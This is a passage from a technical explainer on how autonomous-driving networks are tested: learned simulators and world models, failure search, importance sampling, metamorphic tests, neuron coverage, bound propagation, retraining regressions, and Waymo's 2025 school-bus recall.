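NAVSIM's second version also tests recovery. It uses the method from *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, in which software prepares camera views from up to two metres either side of the human's path and from different distances along it. The network plans once from the real recording and again from these prepared views. The views nearest to where its first plan ended count most in the score. Across 83 planners, this score correlated at 0.89 with closed-loop results in another simulator, nuPlan, compared with 0.83 for the best single-stage score.

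In that comparison, however, nuPlan gave the planners the exact positions of everything around them, so the result does not show whether a camera-based network reacts to the prepared images as it would to real ones. The CARLA comparisons are also limited, since they show only how well an open-loop score predicts driving in a simulator.

### Simulators that learn from recordings

Engineers used to build simulated towns by hand, as in CARLA. Many newer simulators reconstruct a real drive from its recordings. A common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a huge number of small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs. Software adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the recorded images, then renders the scene from new viewpoints.

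These images get worse as the car moves away from the original path, because the cameras never recorded the scene from there. *Argus* (2026) reports that AlpaSim, Nvidia's open-source simulator, deals with this in its 2026 challenge by keeping the car within four metres of the recorded path. The other road users repeat their recorded movements, so if the car brakes harder than the human driver did, a vehicle behind may drive into it, which would be a false alarm.

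A world model instead generates new images as the car drives. Waymo built its World Model on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to generate laser-scanner data as well as camera images. Engineers can turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's examples of simulated scenes include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, and an elephant. The company says the model stays realistic on new routes where reconstructions fail, but its February 2026 announcement gives no figures comparing simulated drives with real ones.

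Nvidia gives much more detail about its own world model in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (June 2026). Nvidia built the model from Cosmos, its general-purpose video model, and trained it on about 21,000 hours of driving in 15 countries. It generates only camera images. At each step, the driving network sends its planned path to AlpaSim, which moves the car and updates a map showing lanes, with boxes for other road users. OmniDreams uses this map, its recent images and a written description of the weather to generate the next camera images, and the network plans again.

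In Nvidia's comparison tests, OmniDreams generated images in batches lasting 533 milliseconds, and the car followed a fixed path during each batch. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car would travel about seven metres before it could respond to anything new, so this setup cannot test whether a network reacts quickly enough when a child steps out just ahead.

Nvidia's engineers ran four drivers through 501 scenes in OmniDreams and in NuRec, a reconstruction-based simulator. The drivers ranked in the same order in both. This result is too weak to support Nvidia's claim that it is direct evidence that OmniDreams is "a faithful proxy of the real world". Three of the four drivers were the same network with four, two or one cameras, so their order was easy to predict. The comparison was also with another simulator rather than with real driving, and it counted incidents only within four metres of the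 recorded path, where reconstructions work best. Further from that path, OmniDreams' images stayed more realistic than NuRec's, but that does not guarantee that the network will drive as it would on a real road.

Nvidia made the highest-ranked driver, a neural network, from OmniDreams itself. In a separate NuRec test, this network collided in 4.2% of scenes, while Nvidia's larger Alpamayo 1.5 network collided in 6.9%. Rear collisions accounted for 2.3 points of this 2.7-point difference. If the vehicles behind were replaying recorded movements, some of the difference may come from collisions that real drivers would have avoided.

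### Shared blind spots

If a driving network and the simulator used to test it learn from the same recordings, both can miss the same rare events. Suppose a mattress slides off a car roof in front of another car once every 10 million miles on average, and a company has recorded 10 million miles. The chance that its recordings contain no such event is e⁻¹, or about 37%. In that case, neither the network nor the simulator has an example to learn from, and the car could pass every simulated test without encountering a falling mattress.

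If the simulator had learned from a different 10 million miles, its data would have a 63% chance of including the event even when the driver's recordings did not. Independent data therefore matters, and testing on new scenes is not enough if the same model generates them, as in the experiment from *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*.

A shared base model can cause the same problem. Waymo's Driver and Simulator come from one large model, and Nvidia's best-ranked driver comes from its simulator. Suppose a base model has learned to treat a person lying in the road as a pile of clothes. A driver based on it might not stop, and a simulator based on it might never make the person move. Nvidia's driver also came first in NuRec, so its high rank did not come only from being tested in a simulator based on the same model. But that does not rule out mistakes that all the models share.

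Waymo says its simulator can show events that the fleet has never encountered because Genie 3 was trained on far more than driving recordings. This probably helps, especially with what unusual things look like. But someone still has to think of simulating an encounter with an elephant, and the model has to predict how the elephant would react to an approaching car. It must also predict what a laser scanner would register, although ordinary videos contain no laser measurements. Engineers cannot tell how accurate these predictions are without real encounters to compare them with.

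Engineers can reduce the overlap by adding events from outside the fleet, such as those in crash reports or staged tests. *DriveE2E* (2025), for example, recreates junction traffic that roadside sensors recorded. Automated searches for failures do not remove the problem, because they can find only events that the simulator can produce.

### Checking a simulator against the road

To check whether a simulator is valid, engineers need paired runs, in which the same version of the network drives on a real road and in a simulated recreation of that recorded drive. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a comparison at Nvidia, with 138 drives through junctions and 75 on curvy roads. The correlation between real and simulated results was above 0.9 for both the car's closest distance to another vehicle and its average distance from the lane centre.

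A correlation this high can save a lot of road testing. The paired runs show how far the simulator tends to be off, and engineers can use that to correct the average from many cheap simulated runs. If there are n paired runs and k additional simulated runs, and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results, then the uncertainty of the estimate, measured as variance, shrinks to a fraction

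1 − ρ² × k / (n + k)

of what the real runs alone would give. For the closest distance at junctions, n was 138, k was 781 and ρ was 0.995, so the formula gives about 0.16. The measured fraction was 0.17, which means that 138 real drives gave as precise an average as 807 would have without the simulator. In the same study, a four-legged robot's simulated and real errors had a correlation of only 0.07, and the simulator saved almost nothing.

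The driving result is encouraging but narrow. Some of the agreement probably comes from recreating the same scene, since a car that was close to others on the road will also start close to them in the simulator. All the drives used one version of the driving network, so the result does not show whether testers could use the simulator to tell a better version from a worse one. Luo and colleagues point out that their method estimates averages and may miss safety-critical problems.

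A simulator can match the real failure rate and still be nearly useless for finding failures. Suppose the taxi company tests 1,000 left turns, each both on the road and in simulation. The real taxi fails in 20 turns and the simulated taxi also fails in 20, so both have a failure rate of 2%. But only two turns are failures in both. The simulator missed 18 real failures and produced 18 that didn't happen on the road, and the correlation between real and simulated failures is 0.08. A useful validity test therefore has to compare individual failures as well as overall rates.

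*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which is not specific to driving, recommends checking not only the success rate but also whether networks rank in the same order in simulation as in reality, and whether they fail under the same kinds of disturbance in both. *Cam2Sim* (2026) compared a driving system's real-world paths and failures with its behaviour in two simulators. The simulator with reconstructed images produced paths closer to the real ones than the conventional simulator did, but the comparison used only three runs in each setting.

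Such broad comparisons are still uncommon. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Although 94% reported some form of measurement or validation, only 61 studies, about a quarter, used more than one of four kinds of measure: sensor realism, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. It is easier to show that simulated images look realistic than to show that the system fails in the same situations in simulation and on the road.

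Engineers also need to specify the conditions in which they have checked the simulator. The taxi company might report that its simulator reproduced 18 of 20 real failures at left turns, in dry daylight, within four metres of the recorded paths. That would be useful evidence for similar turns, but little evidence for turns in heavy rain. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that testers should not rely on a rainfall setting alone, because they need to know whether the simulated rain resembles real rain and affects perception in the same way.

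The most serious failures are the hardest to check, because a paired test of a crash requires a real crash. Engineers can stage some crashes with dummies on a closed course and use near misses on the road as a partial substitute for others. They also need to repeat some paired runs after retraining, since a new version may get into situations where nobody has compared the simulator with reality.

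## Can failures be searched for or ruled out before the road reveals them?

Even a perfectly accurate simulator would leave the taxi company with a problem, because serious failures are rare and most random tests are uneventful. Suppose the taxi collides in one left turn in a million. If the engineers simulate n turns drawn at random from ordinary traffic, and p is the chance of a collision in each, they can expect about np collisions, give or take roughly √(np). The relative error of their estimate is therefore about

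1 / √(np)

To bring it down to 10%, they need about 100 collisions, which takes 100 million turns. If each simulated turn lasts a minute and runs at normal speed, that takes 190 years on one machine, or ten weeks on 1,000. They would have to start again after retraining the network.

Engineers can use several cheaper methods without understanding the network. They can steer the simulation towards collisions, oversample dangerous traffic and correct the results for the oversampling, or check that the network responds consistently to related scenes. If the network is small enough, they can also use its weights to calculate limits on its outputs.

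### Searching for a collision

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines falsification as finding any disturbance that makes a system break a stated rule. A disturbance is anything the simulator can vary, such as the speed of an oncoming car or the moment it brakes. The rule must be precise enough for software to check, for example "the taxi always stays at least half a metre from other vehicles".

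The software can then score each run by how close the taxi came to breaking the rule. Here the score is the smallest gap during the run minus half a metre, so a negative score is a failure. Unlike random testing, a search program uses these scores to choose what to test next. It starts with random left turns, keeps those with the lowest scores, changes them slightly and runs them again. If a slightly faster oncoming car reduces the gap from 3 metres to 2, the program tries an even faster one.

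The engineers also need a rule about making progress. A taxi that never left the stop line would get an excellent safety score.

Falsification tends to find crashes that nobody could have avoided. In Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), Anthony Corso said that for a car in a city "you can always find some pathological situation that's going to cause a crash". *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an early experiment in which the search program found that dense fog disabled the car's perception, and the car stopped mid-drive. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is supposed to drive. If they include dense fog, the engineers have found a serious fault. Otherwise, they have mainly confirmed that they should keep the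 car out of fog, though they may still worry about where it stops.

Adaptive stress testing reduces this problem by looking for the most likely failure. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) describes it as reinforcement learning in which a program chooses disturbances step by step, using a model of how probable each one is, to find the most probable sequence that causes a failure. Suppose the taxi collides if an oncoming driver swerves across two lanes, which happens once in ten billion turns, or speeds up to beat the taxi, which happens once in 5,000. The engineers should work on the second collision first. But they need good data on how often drivers speed up, or the program will rank the failures wrongly.

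Both methods can miss failures. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that a search often settles on one failure, perhaps the most likely or the worst, and leaves the others unexplored. Engineers can partly compensate by starting from many different situations. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) tested Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, starting from reconstructions of real crashes in China. The search covered 84% of the safety-critical scenarios, considerably more than random testing or a standard genetic algorithm.

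A search is most useful if engineers can trace what it finds to a cause. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) also tested Apollo, whose planner consists largely of readable code. They extracted the planner's 80 possible transitions between driving situations, such as from following a lane to approaching a traffic light, and combined them with varied behaviour by other vehicles. In 20,635 tests they found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced by hand to 15 root causes. They patched four of these causes, and the problems they had produced disappeared without apparent side effects.

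The program was searching for failures, so the 520 it found do not mean that Apollo behaves hazardously 2.5% of the time. The engineers could run a similar search on a driving network, but they would have to group the failures by what the scenes had in common and then guess the cause, as in step 3 of the improvement loop.

### Oversampling danger and correcting for it

Importance sampling lets engineers estimate how often a system fails without waiting for rare events to occur naturally. They simulate dangerous events much more often than they happen on the road, then give each resulting crash a smaller weight. With n simulated runs, the estimated crash probability is

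(1/n) × Σ C(x) × P(x) / q(x)

C(x) is 1 if run x ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. P(x) is the probability of that run's traffic on the real road, and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulation.

Suppose an oncoming driver speeds up during one left turn in 10,000, and the engineers make this happen in half of their simulated turns. Each simulated turn in which the driver speeds up gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. The engineers simulate 1,000 turns, and the taxi collides in 50, always after the oncoming driver speeds up. The estimated collision rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 100,000 turns. Random testing would need about five million turns for the same precision.

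The average result is correct only if the altered simulation can still produce every kind of traffic that could cause a crash. If the engineers leave out cyclists, for example, no weighting can account for the missing crashes with cyclists. The engineers also need to know P(x). If drivers really speed up once in 1,000 turns, the taxi is ten times as dangerous as estimated, and simulating more turns will not reveal the mistake.

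Choosing which events to oversample is difficult when dozens of vehicles can each do something different every tenth of a second. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to make this choice. Most of the simulated traffic drove like real traffic, but the network occasionally made one vehicle do something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the tested car. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because almost all the training data showed nothing dangerous. In a preliminary experiment, training succeeded after the researchers discarded the uninformative steps, which made up 99.3% of the total.

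In the researchers' basic test, on a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in about 0.3% of runs, compared with about one in six million in ordinary simulated traffic, so each crash had an average weight of about 1/20,000. To get a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%, ordinary testing needed 190 million runs, enough to see about 30 crashes. Their method needed 91,000 on average, making it about 2,100 times as fast. For simulated trips of 25 kilometres, it was about 940 times as fast.

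The researchers then drove a real car around two test tracks among virtual vehicles. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, instead of more than 20 million. But with so few runs, a rare type of crash with a large weight may not have occurred yet, in which case both the estimate and its apparent uncertainty can be too small. Feng and colleagues encountered a related problem in simulation, where one version of their training method produced more and more crashes but underestimated the crash rate. So an environment that causes many crashes isn't necessarily good for measuring how often they happen.

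The trained traffic also worked on a second driving model without further training, and testing with it was again about 1,000 times as fast as ordinary testing. A company might therefore be able to reuse it in the improvement loop after each update. The study varied mainly the road layout and the movements of other vehicles. It did not vary the weather, so it could not measure failures that depend on rain or glare.

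Later work on the method gives more attention to whether the simulated traffic is realistic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a Driving Intelligence Test that uses the same approach to estimate crash rates, crash types and severity. Its developers adjust how often simulated drivers make particular errors so that each type of crash occurs about as often as in real life. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 2.93 crashes per million miles in the simulated traffic, compared with 3.00 in five years of crash data from Michigan. The adjustment probably explains some of this agreement. The comparison also concerns the simulated human drivers, so it does not show that the simulator predicts how often a driverless car will crash.

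### Changes that should not matter

Often nobody can say exactly what the right steering angle is, but engineers can still say how the answers for two scenes should be related. If they change a pedestrian's orange shirt to a grey coat, the taxi should stop as it did before. A metamorphic test runs the original and changed scenes and compares the results with each other instead of with a correct answer.

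Tian, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *DeepTest*, applied the idea to networks that steered from camera images. They added effects such as blur, fog and rain to recorded images and checked whether the steering stayed close to its original value. They found thousands of apparent errors. The number depends partly on how much difference the test allows, and it had to allow some because small changes in steering are harmless.

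The engineers also have to decide which changes to a scene should not affect how the taxi drives. Adding heavy rain would not qualify, because the taxi should slow down. A metamorphic test can miss an error that affects both the original scene and the changed one. If the taxi ignores all pedestrians, it will pass a test that changes only their clothing, because it will behave the same way in both scenes.

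Some useful relations compare an easy situation with a harder one. If the taxi turns safely through a six-second gap, it should also turn safely through an eight-second gap. Li and colleagues call this property rationality. Another property, determinacy, means that if a car completes a manoeuvre safely, it should also do so when the test starts partway through, from a position and speed it had in the first run. Most of the eight open driving systems they tested did not satisfy both properties, so engineers could not assume that a system that passed one test would also pass in nearby situations.

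### Tests that a safe driver could pass

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, describe critical-configuration testing, a way to create hard tests in which crashes are avoidable. They first measure how quickly a driving system can brake and accelerate. To test a merge, they place a car with right of way on the main road and a stationary vehicle on the road ahead. They calculate how far away both must be for the tested car to merge safely, and concentrate the tests around those distances. Waiting is always a safe option for the tested car. The approaching car uses the same driving system, so its mistakes count too.

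The researchers tested four end-to-end research systems, InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, in CARLA. The cars had to merge, change lanes, cross a road at a yield sign and pass traffic lights. The researchers ran each test five times because CARLA does not always produce the same sensor data for the same situation.

All four systems had accidents while merging and while crossing at yield signs. Most problems occurred near the distance at which a car should switch from waiting to going, where results also varied most between repeated runs. In one merging test, InterFuser's five runs included a safe merge, a safe decision to wait and two kinds of accident. Every system also handled at least one situation safely but had an accident in one that should have been easier. With the approaching car further away than in the merging test above, for example, InterFuser merged safely when the stationary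 vehicle was fairly close, but sometimes had an accident when that vehicle was further ahead.

These results disagreed with those from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public evaluation that scores systems on longer routes. InterFuser came first and Transfuser second on all four sets of routes. Yet Transfuser caused the most accidents in ordinary traffic, including 15 on one set of routes while following other vehicles. The Leaderboard detected no merging accidents for InterFuser, Transfuser or LMDrive. It also counted accidents against the tested system regardless of fault, although other vehicles caused 25 of the 104 accidents in ordinary traffic.

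Leaderboard testing revealed an important fault that critical-configuration testing missed. InterFuser and MILE sometimes drove through lights that had been red for a while, with MILE doing so up to 1.71 times per kilometre. The critical tests concentrated on lights about to change, when driving on can be correct, and both systems appeared to behave well most of the time. The researchers noticed the fault only when they looked more closely and tested the systems with an ordinary red light.

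The overall failure rates were similar to those of four modular systems the team had tested earlier, although only end-to-end systems left the road or changed their assigned route. These findings apply to slow research systems, such as Transfuser, whose top speed was 4 metres per second, about 14 kilometres per hour. A commercial taxi might do much better, but its developers would still need both kinds of test, because a car that handles a difficult merge may still run a red light.

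### Counting active neurons

Testers of ordinary software check how much of the code their tests have run, because code that never ran may contain a fault the tests could not have found. Kim and colleagues' tests of Apollo, for example, ran about 84% of the planner's functions and 63% of the outcomes of the decisions in its code. This measure is useless for a typical driving network because processing a single camera image runs nearly all of the network's code.

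Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore*. A neuron is a small unit of the network that produces a number for each input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. DeepXplore altered images to make several networks trained for the same task give different outputs, and to activate neurons that earlier tests had left inactive. It found thousands of errors, including steering errors on darkened images.

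DeepXplore also searched for disagreements, so those errors do not show that coverage is a good measure of test quality. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examined coverage more directly by adding a reward for activating more neurons to existing methods for generating misleading images. With higher coverage, the tests found fewer defects, the images looked less natural, and the networks' answers were more skewed towards particular categories.

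Coverage can mislead because a fault may depend on a combination of neurons. Suppose one neuron becomes active when a vehicle is waiting opposite the taxi, and another when the road is wet. The taxi pulls out too early only when both are active. One test with a waiting vehicle on a dry road and another with no vehicle on a wet road would together reach 100% coverage of these neurons without revealing the fault. Engineers could count combinations instead, but 100 neurons, each either active or inactive, already have about 10³⁰ combinations.

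Low coverage may still alert engineers to a very uniform set of tests. High coverage says little about whether the car is safe.

### Calculating a limit for every input

Bound propagation uses the weights to calculate what the network could do for a whole range of inputs, including inputs that nobody has tested. A tiny network with two neurons is enough to show how it works. Its input s is the strength of the fog, from 0 for clear air to 1 for dense fog. The neurons compute

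a = max(0, s)
b = max(0, s − 0.5)

and the steering error, in degrees, is

e = a − 2b

An engineer who tests only clear air and dense fog finds no error, because e is 0 in both. But in half-strength fog, a is 0.5 and b is 0, so the error is half a degree.

The simplest calculation takes the range of each neuron separately. Across all fog strengths, a lies between 0 and 1 and b lies between 0 and 0.5, so e must lie between −1 and 1. This range is correct but much wider than necessary, because a reaches 1 only in dense fog, when b is 0.5 rather than 0.

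A method called CROWN gives a narrower range by enclosing each neuron's output between two straight lines. Here b is at most 0.5s, so e is at least s − s = 0. Since b is never negative, e is also at most s, which is at most 1. The range is now 0 to 1.

Splitting the fog strengths into two ranges improves the result further. From 0 to 0.5, b is 0 and e equals s. From 0.5 to 1, b is s − 0.5 and e equals 1 − s. In both ranges e lies between 0 and 0.5, so these are its exact bounds across all fog strengths.

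If the safe limit is 0.6 degrees, the engineer has proved that no fog strength in the tested range pushes the output past it. A real network has too many neurons to treat each one exactly, so the calculated output range is usually wider than the true one. If the calculated range stays within the limit, the true output must too, but if it extends beyond the limit, either the network is unsafe or the calculation may be too loose.

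### The 2026 steering study

Ghalan and colleagues used bound propagation to check whether bad visibility could cause a car to leave its lane. They trained four small steering networks on roads simulated in CARLA, two for a highway and two for an urban arterial road with tighter corners. For each road, they trained one network only in clear conditions and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons. They controlled only the steering, using a single camera, while a separate program kept the car at 20 miles per hour.

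The lane was 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, including its mirrors. A centred car therefore had 0.668 metres, or 2.19 feet, on either side. The researchers had to convert this distance into a limit on steering errors. If a car drives at speed v with wheelbase L and keeps a small steering error d for T seconds, it moves sideways by about

v²T²d / (2L)

The researchers set T to 1.85 seconds, based on the steering errors at which cars began to leave their lane on the highway. A constant error of about 0.84 degrees would then use up the whole margin.

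For each position along the road, they generated a clear image and an image in bad visibility from exactly the same viewpoint. They then blended the two:

blended image = clear image + s × (bad-visibility image − clear image)

At s = 0 the image is clear, and at s = 1 the fog, darkness or low sun has its full effect. The team divided the range of s into 16 parts, calculated how far the steering could move from its clear-weather value in each part, and averaged the result along the route. A network passed if this average stayed within the limit even when s could differ from one position to the next. The arterial road had 133 positions, so testing just ten values of s at each, in every combination, would take 10¹³³ drives. The calculation took minutes on one graphics processor.

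The researchers also drove each network in CARLA with the weather at full strength:

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, all conditions | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial, clear only | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
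| Arterial, all conditions | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

"Certified" means only that the calculated average stayed within the limit. The calculation matched the drives in all six highway cases, but the researchers had chosen T using the highway. On the arterial road, which was a fairer test, it matched the drives in four of six cases.

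For the arterial network trained only in clear conditions, the average steering error at full strength was 0.69 times the limit in fog and 0.37 times the limit in low sun, so the network would have passed in both conditions if the error had been calculated only at full strength. But the error peaked at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the limit in fog at a strength of 0.41 and 1.87 times the limit in low sun at a strength of 0.60.

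In both conditions, the car left its lane at full strength, where the calculated error was well within the limit. Something other than these peaks, which Ghalan and colleagues give as the explanation, must therefore have contributed. For example, left and right errors can cancel out in the average even though one of them is enough to push the car out of its lane. The researchers have not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths, so nobody knows whether it would do worse there. The fog peak is also so close to the limit that setting T to 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85 would bring it just inside.

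The two disagreements in the last row have a different cause. The network trained in all conditions stayed within the limit at any single strength of fog or darkness. It exceeded the limit, by about 20%, only when the strength varied from position to position in the most harmful way. This possibility matters because real fog can be patchy, but the CARLA drives could not have revealed it, since CARLA applies the same fog to the whole road.

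Even a certified network can come very close to leaving its lane. In low sun on the arterial road, the certified network strayed 2.19 feet from the centre, which is the entire margin. The calculation measures only how much the weather changes the steering, so it leaves out the 1.30 feet the car already strayed in clear conditions.

The proof also covers less than one might expect from the number 10¹³³. The researchers checked one camera position about every 14 metres, so it doesn't cover images from positions in between. A blend of a clear and a foggy image may not look like lighter fog, and a blend of day and night may look like nothing a camera would record. The researchers first tried a mathematical model of fog, but abandoned it because the network reacted much more strongly to its images than to CARLA's, even though the two looked fairly similar. They left out rain because CARLA renders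 it partly at random.

Network size is another obstacle. Corso and colleagues consider networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for such proofs, and Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 Super is in that range. Ghalan and colleagues trained small networks to keep the calculation manageable, but small networks are harder to train well. None of the 16 additional networks they trained for the arterial road in all conditions passed a stricter driving test.

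### Failures, fruitless searches and proofs

If a search finds a collision, the engineers know that this version of the taxi can fail in that simulated situation. They do not yet know how often the situation occurs or whether the real taxi would fail too. To test the real taxi, they may need to stage the situation on a closed course. They can also save the simulated scene and rerun it after every update.

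A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. Corso and colleagues note that confidence grows as the search continues without a failure, but engineers usually cannot turn that confidence into a probability, because the search does not sample traffic at random. They can still test the search program on a known fault. The taxi company has a version of its driving system that pulled out too early in four of 5,000 left turns. If the program cannot find that fault in a week, a week without failures is weak evidence that the next version is safe. Finding the fault within an hour would make a failure-free week more reassuring, at least for faults of a similar kind.

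A proved bound covers every input in the chosen set, so engineers don't need to search that set any further. But the bound applies only to the weights it was calculated for, so they have to repeat the calculation after retraining. They must also define the set of inputs mathematically. Ghalan and colleagues could do this for a blend of two images. Nobody has yet defined a set that contains every way a van, its driver and the traffic behind it might look and move while the taxi waits to turn left.

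## Why does improvement by trial and error slow down or go backwards?

Improvement by trial and error tends to be quick at first, because common failures appear every day and give engineers plenty of recordings to train on. Later repairs usually achieve less. Retraining can spoil behaviour that was fine before, and engineers can misidentify the cause of a failure. Their test suites also become less useful the more they are used, and the remaining failures may be so rare that fixing one hardly reduces the total number of failures.

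### How retraining breaks things that worked

Retraining can change any weight in the network, and the same weights help to produce its behaviour in many different situations. Suppose one small training step reduces the error on example A, a left turn. The error on example B, a merge, then changes by approximately

−η × (g_A · g_B)

η is the size of the step. g_A and g_B are lists showing how much, and in which direction, each weight affects the error on A and on B. The dot means that we multiply the two lists weight by weight and add up the results. If the left turn and the merge mostly need the same changes to the weights, the sum is positive and both errors fall. If they need opposite changes, the merge gets worse as the left turn gets better.

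Engineers can train the network on old and new examples together, as in DAgger, so that it has to fit both. But training reduces the average error, so the network can get worse on a few rare examples while improving on many common ones.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem in image classifiers and used the term "negative flip" for a case that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. An overall score hides these flips. For example, if the old network fails in 5,000 of 100,000 recorded scenes and the new one fails in 4,000, the new network may have fixed 1,000 scenes and broken none, or fixed 3,000 and broken 2,000.

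Their remedy is to penalise the new network during training when its answers differ from the old network's, especially on examples the old network got right. This reduces negative flips, but a strong penalty also makes it harder for the network to change where it should. The penalty directly protects only the examples in the training data, so it offers little protection in rare situations that nobody recorded.

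### Equal scores, different driving

Retraining the network on the same data can change how the car drives. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs produce two different networks.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in this randomness (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). The standard deviation of their accuracy was about a tenth of a percentage point on ordinary test images and roughly two points on heavily pixelated ones. The researchers found a similar pattern in networks that detect eye disease, which scored alike on photographs from familiar cameras but differed on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

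A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. Koopman's orange shirts are a simple example. Procedures for training driving networks have this weakness too. Codevilla, Santana and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly with different random starts, and its success rate in the CARLA simulator varied considerably (*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, 2019).

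The random start of training complicates every comparison between an old version and a new one. If the taxi hesitates less after retraining, the new examples may have helped, or the engineers may have had a lucky start. They can find out by training several networks with the new examples and several without, although this is expensive for a large model. Scenes in which these networks disagree are also worth testing further, because the training data evidently did not determine what the car should do there.

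### Why rare regressions escape

Suppose the old version of the taxi mishandles 1% of its encounters with stopped school buses, and the new version mishandles 2%. The engineers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. If p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, they need about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

encounters with each version, which here comes to 2,300. If a taxi meets a stopped school bus once every 1,000 miles, that takes 2.3 million miles per version. If the failure rate instead doubles from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, the engineers need about 235,000 encounters, or 235 million miles. They will probably have replaced both versions by then.

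Engineers can detect a regression sooner by running both versions through the same simulated scenes and checking which results changed, because neither version can then look better just by getting easier scenes. But the test suite has to include the kind of scene that triggers the failure, and the simulator has to reproduce that failure. Otherwise the first evidence may come from the road, as it did at Waymo in the autumn of 2025.

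### Waymo and the school buses

When a school bus in the United States stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. Passing it then is illegal in all 50 states, according to Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*.

Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature caused no trouble at school buses until a software release dated August 20, 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September. The release changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do, and this altered the effect of the feature. A car would now slow or stop for a school bus, determine that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the bus's lights were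 still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes one of these incidents, which took place in Atlanta on September 22. A Waymo car with no safety driver approached the right side of the bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and turned left past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after seeing news coverage. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

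Waymo's engineers had also noticed that their cars were passing school buses more often, and in October they identified the behaviour. On October 30 a company committee approved a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. After what Waymo calls successful validation, it installed the update in stages between November 5 and November 17. The update was meant to stop the cars from prioritising getting out of another vehicle's way over waiting for a school bus.

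The school district in Austin, Texas, kept recording violations with the cameras on its buses. On November 24, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf about 19 incidents there and whether the company had developed a fix. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

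School Bus Fleet reports that the district complained of five violations after Waymo assured it in a November 5 letter that software updates were in place. These five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars did not receive it until November 17. An incident on December 1 is stronger evidence. A district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses* said the bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute when the Waymo passed it.

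Waymo filed its recall on December 10. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo reported 12 citations related to the behaviour, the last for an incident on November 14, and no collisions.

More violations followed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, opened its own investigation on January 23, 2026. By then Austin had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026). Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* describes another case on March 25.

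On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished installing its software fix. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

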